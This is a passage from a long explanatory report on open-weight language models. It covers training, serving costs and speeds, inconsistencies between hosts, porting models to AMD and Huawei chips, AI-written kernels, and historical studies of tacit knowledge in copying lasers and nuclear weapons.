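- **Practice environments.** Each attempt needed its own isolated computer with a copy of a project. Cursor's platform can start more than 500 of these a second and manage hundreds of thousands at once.
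- **A product to copy.** Cursor trained the model against a duplicate of its live service, so the tools worked as they would for customers. Its users also give it a source of further learning that no download includes.
- **Tests.** CursorBench tasks require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in common public tests, and their instructions are much shorter and vaguer.
- **Specialist engineers.** They wrote their own low-level programs for Nvidia's chips. In one of them, a faster but less exact form of division made training fail after about a hundred steps.

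Cursor released several of its chip programs and described its training method in detail. Someone with open weights and a small budget could also train a model in the harness it will use, as Cursor did, for example by combining Polar with a much smaller model. They would still have to supply their own tasks and a way to check the results.

Cursor's success supports the argument that open weights let more companies compete with the leading laboratories, but Cursor was already a large company with a popular product. In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and has since done so. *The Batch* reported that Cursor was by then training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware and might soon stop using Moonshot's weights.

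## Measurements of running services: speed, cost and fidelity

Open weights, fine-tuned or not, have to be run quickly, cheaply and without errors. The serving engines are free, and several groups have measured them in detail. Their measurements help show how much of a large company's advantage remains when everyone has the same weights and software.

### What happens when a model answers

When the programmer's harness sends a request to a model, the serving engine handles it in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the input tokens together. At each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look up information from earlier ones. The engine stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

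In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the weights and the cache from memory and does fairly little arithmetic with them. Memory speed therefore limits decode, while computing power limits prefill. Users notice prefill as the wait before the first word and decode as the speed at which the rest of the answer appears.

Memory also determines who can run a model at all. The weights take up

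memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each it needs 0.8 terabytes, enough to fill ten of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips before the engine stores any cache. The real figure is somewhat higher because DeepSeek keeps some of the weights at 8 bits. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX*, a set of tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which leaves about 10 gigabytes for the cache on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. The same model needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, the precision Liu and Han used for their local Qwen models.

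The cache grows with every token of every conversation in progress. When Quilici and colleagues ran V4 Pro on eight B200 chips, they had room to cache about 22 million tokens. Eight B300s, which have 50% more memory, had room for about 43 million, because the weights take up the same amount of space on both. The median agent request in these tests had 88,000 input tokens, so the smaller server could hold about 250 such conversations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how long the requests are.

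### What each optimisation gains and breaks

Batching is the most important way to cut costs. A chip reads all the weights involved to produce one token for one user, and it can use the same read to produce a token for each of a hundred users. But each user then waits longer for the next token, and each conversation needs its own cache.

The engine can skip prefill for any part of an agent's history that it has already processed and still holds in cache. In agent traffic this can apply to more than 95% of the input, but the request has to reach the chip that holds its cache. In one test with the open-weight model MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues divided the cache among four chips. The server reused 28.8% of the input when 96.0% was possible. Under a slightly heavier load, the divided layout produced 40% fewer tokens than a shared one.

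Engines can also move old caches to a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but much larger. For DeepSeek V4, this raised vLLM's output by 81.7% compared with recomputing the caches that no longer fit on the chips.

Quantisation saves memory and speeds up reading, and it works best when the chip has circuits for the format. SemiAnalysis reports that on the B200, Nvidia's own 4-bit format made Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 between 2.45 and 2.74 times cheaper to serve than another 4-bit format. But rounding can make answers worse, especially long ones, where small errors can accumulate. DeepSeek publishes V4 Pro partly in 4-bit form, so a host that uses the original files adds no further rounding.

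Speculative decoding speeds up the writing phase. A small helper model guesses one or more tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses in a single step. If the helper guesses one token ahead and is right 70% of the time, each step produces an average of 1.7 tokens. If done correctly, this doesn't change the quality of the answers. It works best when the chips have computing power to spare, and in large batches the checking can take more time than it saves. It also has to work with the rest of the serving software. For some time, vLLM couldn't combine it with one common way of splitting K3 across servers, which made the B200 slow on that model.

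Spreading a model over many chips matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest open ones. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for any one token, according to vLLM. The router picks 8 of 256 experts per layer, so

average tokens per expert = tokens in the batch × 8 / 256.

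In a batch of 32 tokens, each expert gets just one, so the chip reads that expert's weights to do very little work. Giving each expert 32 tokens takes a batch of 1,024. Putting only a few experts on each chip frees memory for cache, which allows larger batches. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from the group behind the SGLang engine, describes two drawbacks of this arrangement: the chips spend a lot of time exchanging data, and popular experts overload some chips while others wait.

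Engineers deal with the second problem by copying popular experts onto several chips. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports that a better way of dividing work among the copies raised throughput by another 0.84% to 7.34%.

Separating prefill from decode avoids another kind of delay. If the same chips do both, a burst of new prompts holds up every answer in progress (jianyuh, 2026, *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*). Large services therefore use one group of chips for prefill, then send the cache over the network to another group for decode. Mistakes in the transfer can be hard to see, and a speed test alone would have missed one in SGLang. In a test where the model had to find a fact in a 127,500-token text shared by many requests, it succeeded in only 2 of 128 attempts because parts of the cache had landed in the wrong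 places. After a repair, it succeeded in all 128.

### Reproducing DeepSeek's service

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints DeepSeek's early 2025 account of how it served V3 and R1 to the public. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips in servers of eight. Each prefill group spread the experts over 32 chips, with nine on each, and each decode group spread them over 144 chips, with two on each. Each group's total includes 32 spare copies of popular experts.

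Over 24 hours, DeepSeek's service read 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from cache, and wrote 168 billion output tokens. A server read about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, or wrote about 14,800. At these speeds, the day's tokens would need about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, which matches the average of 227 servers that DeepSeek reported.

At $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072. If every user had paid R1's prices, revenue would have been $562,027 and profit would have been 545% of the cost. Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was priced lower, the app and website were free, and night-time use was discounted. The cost excludes staff.

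The account described the design, and DeepSeek had published several of the components as open-source code, but others still had to put them together. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the SGLang team announced in May that it had done so on 96 H100 chips. The table compares tokens per second per server.

| System | Prefill, without cache hits | Decode |
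|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, live service | about 32,200 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek, published test | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, measured | 50,302 | 22,282 |
| SGLang, partly simulated | 59,337 | 17,373 |

SGLang's measured decode speed was higher than DeepSeek's, but its test used shorter inputs and twice the batch size. The last row is a fairer comparison and comes within 7% of DeepSeek's result. For prefill, the team simulated a perfectly balanced load. For decode, it simulated the slower attention step and the extra tokens from speculative decoding, because SGLang could not yet combine speculative decoding with the rest of the system.

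The measured results have limits too. The software arranged the experts using the same kind of data that the team then tested on, and real traffic varies more. Rearranging the experts raised decode throughput 2.54 times. Users would also have waited 2 to 5 seconds for the first token.

The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. This figure seems to cover only the decode servers. One server generates 22,282 tokens a second, or about 80 million an hour, and its eight chips cost $16 an hour at $2 each, which works out to $0.20 per million. Dividing DeepSeek's whole daily cost by its output gives $0.52 per million, which includes the cost of reading the input.

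Outsiders came close to a leading laboratory's serving speed in about two months and published the code. But the group was large, with more than 40 people named in the acknowledgements, including engineers from Nvidia and LinkedIn. Atlas Cloud lent the chips, which would cost about $4,600 a day to rent at the same price. By September, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 13,386 output tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's next generation of hardware, 4.8 times the H100 result.

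### The engines in 2026

Free software supported DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release in April 2026. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced support for both serving the model and training it further. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, confirmed that most of the published recipes for vLLM and SGLang on Nvidia's newer chips worked without major problems.

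The software kept improving after that. Serving V4 Pro on B200 chips at 50 tokens a second per user, vLLM produced about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt on the first day and nearly 500,000 six weeks later. The hardware was the same, so a holder could get the improvement by updating the engine. On AMD's chips, which were almost unusably slow at first, performance improved more than a hundredfold in 26 days.

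Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, had a worse start. Part of its code assumed that a model represents each token as 4,096 numbers, while V4 Pro uses 7,168. A check at first stopped the model from running. Nvidia's engineers removed the check but left the assumption in place, so for more than a week the engine ran V4 Pro without reporting an error and produced invalid text, which a small holder of the weights could reasonably have blamed on the model. Shan and colleagues found the fault and wrote the repair.

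vLLM and SGLang are still free, but the teams behind them have founded companies, Inferact and RadixArk, which have each raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of their improvements still go into the public code. What they choose to improve is another matter. Quilici and colleagues report that K3 runs poorly on Nvidia's older generation, which includes the H100 and H200, partly because the developers have not made it a priority. Holders with little money are more likely to have older chips. The user who needed several repairs to get K3 running on sixteen H200s may have met the same problem.

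The cost of a token depends heavily on how fast each user wants it. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues calculated that V4 Pro costs $0.156 per million output tokens on Nvidia's GB300, a rack of 72 connected chips, at 50 tokens a second per user. At 200 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives $2.10 for the same hardware and $1.41 for the cheapest chip, the B300. The two calculations used different software, but cost should rise with speed because faster answers require smaller batches. On realistic agent traffic, none of the chips with results reached 200 tokens a second per user.

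Renters pay more than these costs, but much less than they would for closed models. At launch, V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and the smaller V4 Flash cost $0.28 (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for their leading models.

### The same weights on different hosts

Moonshot found that hosts often failed to run open models properly. After it released K2 Thinking, users complained of benchmark scores well below the published ones. Many of the cases came from wrong settings for how the software picks each token, so Moonshot fixed those settings in its own service. It then saw a large difference on another benchmark between its service and an outside host, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

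Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the testing kit that Moonshot published in response. One test checks that the host enforces the right settings. Others check image handling, tool calls and long mathematical answers. The long answers reveal cache errors and excessive quantisation that short questions miss. The tool-call test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. The sixth test, a full coding benchmark, is not public.

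Running everything in sequence took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, or 240 chip-hours, which would cost about $480 at $2 per chip-hour. A hospital could afford that, though it would need someone to interpret the results. Moonshot uses its own service as the standard, and it has a motive to find fault with these hosts because it competes with them in selling access to its models. However, independent comparisons have reached similar conclusions.

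In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on many hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the largest differences appeared on the 2025 AIME. Each host attempted the 30 questions 32 times, for a total of 960 attempts, so chance would move a score near 90% by only about one point. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex both fell about 10% short of the leading hosts, according to *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* (ndurner). On a set of difficult science questions, Bedrock was 6.3 points behind. Amazon and Google were two of the largest cloud companies, so size did not guarantee a correct set-up. Later tests gave higher scores, which suggests that the hosts fixed some of the faults after they became public.

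*Token Arena* (2026) still found differences among 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120b. The fastest produced 2,988 tokens a second and the slowest 248, and prices varied threefold. Scores on the 2025 AIME differed by 12.5 points, which the study attributes to "Turbo" versions running at 8-bit precision. A broader quality score varied by only 4.8 points, so most users would probably have noticed the differences in speed before the errors.

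Price is a poor guide to how a service performs. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts charge similar prices for popular models but differ much more in speed, and that some offer a shorter context window. The developer's own service was not always the fastest. The cost of a task can also be hard to predict from listed prices. In a comparison of 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b by Artificial Analysis, the average cost of completing a task varied by a factor of 10.5.

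Nor are these errors confined to companies that run other people's models. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude had become worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three faults in its own serving system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises them:

- A routing error involving the context window sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
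- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some of the output of three models, for between four and nine days.
- A hidden bug in the software that translates programs for TPUs affected how Claude Haiku 3.5 picked its tokens, for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and each fault showed up differently on different hardware. This made the reports confusing, and the company took weeks to find the causes, even though it had made the model and had users worldwide to notice problems. A holder who runs one model on one kind of chip has fewer places to look. But nobody outside the developer can tell a serving fault from a weak model without a reference to compare against. Moonshot's kit supplies one for Kimi. For other open models, the nearest substitute is to repeat the developer's published tests, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

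### Why large services pay less per token

The cost of running a model comes down to

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips / millions of tokens produced per hour.

A service has to rent enough chips to hold the weights, however many users it has. The user who ran K3 on sixteen H200s got about 17 tokens a second for a single request, or 61,200 an hour. At $2 per chip per hour, those machines would cost $32 an hour, or about $520 per million tokens, which is 150 times the launch price of V4 Pro. The same machines could have served many more people at little extra cost.

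Scale helps in other ways too. Large batches use mixture-of-experts models efficiently and even out the load between experts. With many users, more requests share the same opening text, so the cache saves more work. The code for wide layouts such as DeepSeek's 144-chip decode groups is available to anyone, but these layouts are worthwhile only with enough traffic to fill them. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek could also switch servers to research and training at night, when fewer people used its service, whereas a hospital that rents a server has no such use for it.

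Suppose the hospital rents one eight-chip server for a large open model at $2 per chip per hour, or $384 a day. If 200 staff each generate 20,000 output tokens a day, the hospital pays $96 per million tokens. To match a price of $3.48 per million, it would have to produce about 110 million tokens a day. The threshold is lower if staff send long documents, because hosts also charge for input. Still, a small organisation would usually pay many times more to run a large model itself than to use a hosted one, so its reason for running one would have to be privacy or independence.

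A model with 27 billion parameters is small enough to fit on a graphics card that an office may already own, and then an idle hour costs almost nothing. But if the office has to rent a chip at $2 an hour, even a small model is hard to justify on price. V4 Flash at $0.28 per million tokens is cheaper unless the chip produces more than 170 million tokens a day.

The disadvantage is also smaller for work that can wait. The hospital could collect its referral letters during the day, process them overnight in batches large enough to keep the chips busy, and give up the rented server in the morning. The programmer can't do this because she needs each answer before her next step. To keep the chips busy, she would have to share a server with enough other people, which a hosting company arranges.

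## Porting cases: running open models on chips not made by Nvidia

Developers usually write and test the free serving engines on Nvidia's chips first, but other chips can have advantages. AMD's MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes. On paper, that is enough to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights and leave about 0.7 terabytes for the cache. The weights don't fit on a server with eight Nvidia B200s. In China, where US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips, Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative.

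Anyone who has a model's weights and chooses a chip not made by Nvidia still needs software that runs the model correctly and fast on that chip. CUDA is that software for Nvidia's chips.

### What CUDA includes

CUDA is a collection of software that Nvidia and its customers have built up over many years. It has several layers:

- The compiler translates code that people can read into instructions for the chip.
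- Kernels are small programs that run on the chip, each of which carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A language model uses the same few kernels constantly, so one slow kernel can slow down everything.
- Libraries contain ready-made kernels and choose a suitable one for each job. Nvidia's cuBLAS does this for matrix multiplication.
- Communication software moves data between chips. Nvidia's version is called NCCL.
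- Debugging tools show where a program crashes or wastes time.
- The last layer is other people's code, such as serving engines and research programs that engineers tuned on Nvidia's chips, along with the tests that keep it working.

Nvidia's rivals have their own equivalents of its CUDA software. AMD's is ROCm, which closely resembles CUDA and is mostly open source, and Huawei's is CANN. Google's TPU chips rely on a compiler called XLA, which takes a description of a whole calculation and generates the chip's instructions, so programmers write fewer kernels by hand. One of the three faults that made Claude worse in 2025 was in this compiler.

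Translating CUDA programs is a shortcut to running them on other chips. AMD has tools that rewrite CUDA source code for its own chips, and most programs then run with little further work. ZLUDA, a free project, runs existing CUDA programs on other companies' chips without rewriting them. But a translated program still uses a method designed for a different chip, so it may run slowly.

### Why a translated program can be slow

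*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how Meta moved the training of its recommendation models, which choose what to show each user, to AMD's MI350X, a close relative of the MI355X. The MI350X's specifications nearly match those of Nvidia's B200, with the same memory speed and about 2% more computing power. A direct port still left a lot of speed unused, and after further work the models trained up to 1.5 times as fast.

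Nvidia's chips run threads in fixed groups of 32, while AMD's MI350X runs them in groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 gives correct results on the MI350X but may leave part of each group idle.

Others come from the layout of the chip. One of Meta's kernels counts the invalid row numbers in a batch of data. In the original version, every thread that found one added to a single shared total, and threads have to take turns when they update the same number. The B200 can combine nearby updates in its cache, but the MI350X has eight smaller chips that have to coordinate with one another. When the share of invalid row numbers rose from zero to 20%, the kernel took 8.5 times as long on the MI350X and 3.3 times as long on the B200.

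After the repair, the threads in each block of 1,024 add up their counts in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on for ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). One thread then adds the block's sum to the shared total. This cut the number of updates to that total from about a million to about a thousand, and at 20% invalid rows the AMD chip became 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's.

Meta and AMD made many such changes. Four adjustments to one attention kernel cut its running time from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds. AMD's communication library had been half as fast as Nvidia's, partly because it sent data in 128-byte pieces while the chip handles memory in 64-byte units. Sending 64 bytes at a time doubled the speed of two common operations, and other fixes helped bring the library within 10% to 15% of the speed of Nvidia's.

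Across a representative set of Meta's models, the AMD chips reached 101% of the B200's average throughput. Their power limit was higher, at 1,000 watts compared with 750, so they may have used a third more electricity for about the same throughput. The results don't transfer directly to open language models, because recommendation models use thousands of matrix shapes, which makes them harder to tune, and training is harder to port than inference. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 of the AMD chips but has not published a comparison.

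SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that one repair to the serving engine vLLM in March 2026 raised the speed of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on AMD's MI355X chip from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens a second for each user. The fault was in how vLLM selected AMD's fast kernels for the model's type of attention. Neither the chip nor the weights changed. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports gains of up to 19 times in tokens per chip between February and May, again from software alone.

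In February, Kimi K2.5 ran so slowly on AMD's chips that a user could reasonably have concluded they were useless for it. A few weeks later, a free update made the model about twelve times as fast on them. Large services have engineers who can find such a fault themselves, but small holders of the weights usually have to wait for a fix.

### Keeping up with Nvidia

A port needs continued work because both the models and the rival software keep changing. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis found that AMD's communication library was behind Nvidia's and improving more slowly. AMD also lacked good support for separating prefill from decode.

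By July 2026 AMD had closed much of this gap. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, write that SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI chips. They now rate its chances as great if it solves two problems, one with manufacturing its new server racks and the other a shortage of chips for its own programmers.

The shortage matters because open-source projects such as vLLM rely on automatic tests to catch errors. vLLM accepts a proposed change only if it passes the compulsory tests. If few of these run on AMD's chips, a change that works on Nvidia's can break AMD's version without anyone noticing. AMD had aimed, by its July event, for its compulsory vLLM tests to cover at least 90% of what Nvidia's covered, but it missed the target after managers moved chips away from the team. Nvidia has more than ten times as many chips in stable clusters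 for its own developers.

AMD's next chip, the MI455X, uses different instructions from the MI355X, so it needs its own kernels and tests. But it runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, which should make some translated code faster.

The missing pieces are often advanced features that large services use. AMD now has a free program, based on similar software from SGLang, that sends each request to the servers that hold its cache and can separate prefill from decode. *CHUNDER* (Lemphers, Twelftree and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to serve Qwen3 with a million-token context on AMD's chips. Open models had relied heavily on CUDA for contexts that long.

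### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The reports attributed the failure to unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for training and used Ascend for inference.

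Inference is easier to move because the weights stay fixed and engineers can tune the software for one model. DeepSeek's experimental V3.2-Exp model supported Ascend when it was released in September 2025, and so did V4 in April 2026. Tom's Hardware describes V4 Pro as the first DeepSeek model built around Ascend from the start.

On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the serving framework behind its own service, with support for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026), DeepSeek also released a component that formats requests and processes replies as its own service does. This addresses the kind of problem V4's users had in April, when the model came without a standard chat template. But at first DeepInfer supported only one version of V4.1 Flash, so people using other models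 could study the code but not run it as it was.

On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses in production on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the licence, Apache 2.0, is a permissive one and that the published speeds come from two hours of DeepSeek's own traffic:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average input | about 98,000 tokens |
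| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Writing speed for each request | about 138 tokens a second |

These results depend heavily on the cache. If 97.2% of a 98,000-token input is already cached, the chips process only about 2,700 new tokens. Without the cache they would process all 98,000, about 36 times as many, and the first token would take much longer to arrive.

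DeepSeek has not released all of the software behind its live service. In *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026), Zhong Xinlong of the research institute CCID explains that three parts are not yet fully public: the cache that many machines share, the software that coordinates prefill and decode, and the software that balances requests between copies of the model. An outside team that installs the released code should not expect the published speeds until it finds or writes substitutes for the rest.

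The released parts are still useful. DeepSeek's engineers reworked the main calculations, memory use and communication between chips to suit Ascend. The engine also prepares the next batch of requests while the chip is working on the current one, so the chip doesn't sit idle. Zhong thinks outside teams and makers of other Chinese chips can now learn directly from DeepSeek's experience with real traffic.

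DeepSeek also says the service earns 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to 叶's (2026) report for China's National Business Daily, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. That figure is revenue, and without the cost of running a chip, we can't tell whether Ascend is cheaper than Nvidia's hardware for the same work.

The chips are also a limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Huawei's CANN software is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. But decode, the stage when a model writes its answer, depends mainly on memory speed, and the version of the 950 built for decode has about the same memory speed as the H100. If that version costs around $20,000, as Epoch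 AI assumes, it offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Good software could therefore make it competitive for decode, at least for customers who can get one.

### Post-training on a thousand Ascend chips

Training on Ascend has also progressed since DeepSeek's failed runs. A group that includes Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen reported that it had completed post-training of DeepSeek V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, adjusting all 1.6 trillion of the model's weights rather than training a small adapter. Tom's Hardware attributes the news to Shenzhen's city government, via the *South China Morning Post*.

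The run is plausible as far as memory goes. Full fine-tuning can take 16 bytes per weight, which comes to about 25.6 terabytes for V4 Pro. Each 910C has 128 gigabytes, so 200 chips could hold that much, and 1,000 would leave plenty of room for working data.

The announcement gives no benchmark scores, running time or comparison with Nvidia's chips, so it isn't clear whether the model improved or how much of the time the chips were doing useful work. Tom's Hardware accepts that the result is a real step for the platform but compares it to other Chinese state claims made without evidence. Post-training is also much smaller than the first training run, which for V4 Pro covered more than 32 trillion tokens.

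For people outside the group, the main question is whether the training code for Ascend becomes public. Someone with a few Ascend chips could not retrain V4 Pro even with that code, but might use it to fine-tune a much smaller model.

### Kernels written by AI

Meta, AMD and DeepSeek relied on teams of specialists. If AI can do most of the specialists' work, a holder of the weights with fewer resources may not need such a team.

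At AMD's event in July 2026, Tom Brown, who is in charge of Anthropic's computing, described how Claude had moved an Anthropic model to AMD's chips. The company had expected a big project, but one engineer gave Claude the task on a rack of MI355 chips AMD had supplied and left it running over the weekend. On Monday the team had a chart of the model's speed on the new hardware, and the speed had climbed throughout the weekend, according to 李 in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, a report from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

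In a November presentation to investors ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had brought one model's prompt processing to a usable speed on AMD's MI355X in about three days, compared with 6 to 12 months for the traditional approach. Claude ported or wrote nearly all of the kernels, with little human intervention. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, and the Chinese technology news site 快科技, in *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), covered the presentation.

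The 12 months and the three days may not cover the same amount of work. According to the Chinese article, adopting a new chip platform usually takes dozens of engineers several months, and that work includes much more than prompt processing. A footnote limits Anthropic's three-day figure to prompt processing for one model on one chip, excluding decode, training and further tuning. The real saving may still be very large, but dividing 12 months by three days exaggerates it.

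Porting kernels suits AI agents unusually well because a computer can check the results. The new kernel has to produce the same numbers as the old one, to within rounding error, and a timer shows whether it is faster. Zhang and colleagues describe a simple loop at Meta in which agents compile the translated code, read the error messages and make repairs until it compiles. If AMD has no equivalent of some rarely used CUDA library, the agents write a small substitute.

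Meta's engineers also wrote instructions for agents based on what they knew about tuning AMD's chips, and the agents then made kernels 1.6 to 2 times as fast. The instructions helped, as the better skill files did for coding agents.

A port can compile and still run the model incorrectly. An agent that checked only for crashes would have approved the Nvidia engine that garbled DeepSeek V4 Pro's output. Whoever sets up the agent has to know that it needs reference answers and get them from a service that runs the model correctly.

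### Who can do without Nvidia

Anthropic's three-day port does not directly help anyone else, because the kernels were for its own closed model. To do the same for an open model, a holder of its weights would need a strong enough AI model, the target chips to test on and someone who can judge the results.

The AI model is probably the easiest to get, since anyone can pay for access to a strong commercial one. Anthropic used its own Mythos Preview, so its result is little evidence of how well an open-weight model such as K3 would do the job.

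The chips may be harder to get. Shan and colleagues point out that every coding agent needs chips to test its code on, and that one engineer may now run dozens of agents. Even AMD doesn't have enough chips. Nvidia's engineers can also use AI, and they can test more ideas because they have over ten times as many development chips. Agents may therefore not narrow the gap between the two companies. The hospital could rent a server of AMD chips for a week to port a single model, but it couldn't rent a cluster large enough to work on software that spans many machines.

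Porting also requires judgement, but a company doesn't have to be huge to have it. SemiAnalysis, which is not an AI laboratory, uses agents to help get new open models running on AMD's chips on the day of release. But its staff use AMD's software daily and send AMD more bug reports than anyone else.

Most holders will benefit less directly, through code that others publish. Meta contributed its improvements to PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, and to ROCm. AMD and Anthropic have agreed to use Claude to speed up development of AMD's software over several years. Most of AMD's kernels are open source, so anyone who runs an open model on AMD's chips could gain from that work just by updating their software.

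This route works best for popular models. AMD, Nvidia and the teams behind the serving engines hurry to support new releases from Moonshot or DeepSeek, and an adapter the hospital trains for one of those models uses mostly the same kernels as the original. A small laboratory's model with an unusual design may not get the same support, so its users would have to write the missing kernels or have an AI write them. Until then, they would probably be better off with Nvidia's chips.

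## Reproduction attempts and case histories: know-how that files do not carry

Anthropic's agents could port kernels in days partly because working kernels already existed as code, which the agents could copy and check their work against. Much of what engineers know is not written down. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century with the remark, quoted in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is that most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would keep a beginner upright.

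Two studies from the sociology of science examined what happens when people try to copy a technology from documents alone.

### Lasers built from articles

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to, and Collins interviewed people at all of them for *The TEA Set* (1974). The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, which included internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or had hired someone from one.

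A laser's circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode but not how far away it should sit. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that a builder with only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

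Documents could also make a task look harder than it was. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and could not make them. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that collaboration would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

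Some of this knowledge was withheld rather than tacit in Polanyi's sense. The universities were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". An outsider can rediscover and publish a detail that a competitor has kept back, but may need a visit or many failed attempts to find one that the competitor has never noticed.

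Seven laboratories is a small sample, and the literature later improved. By 1974, an article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

### Bombs built from a diagram

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked the same question about nuclear weapons. Their study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories and on the history of several national programmes.

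The physicists who planned the first bomb thought the design would be easy once they had the uranium or plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1942 that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of whom worked on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

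The Soviet Union then tried to copy the result. The spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a diagram and a detailed description, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but the work still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory, but it took five years and ended up with a somewhat different design. American officials said that Pakistan needed several years to master a weapon even though it had received a proven Chinese design.

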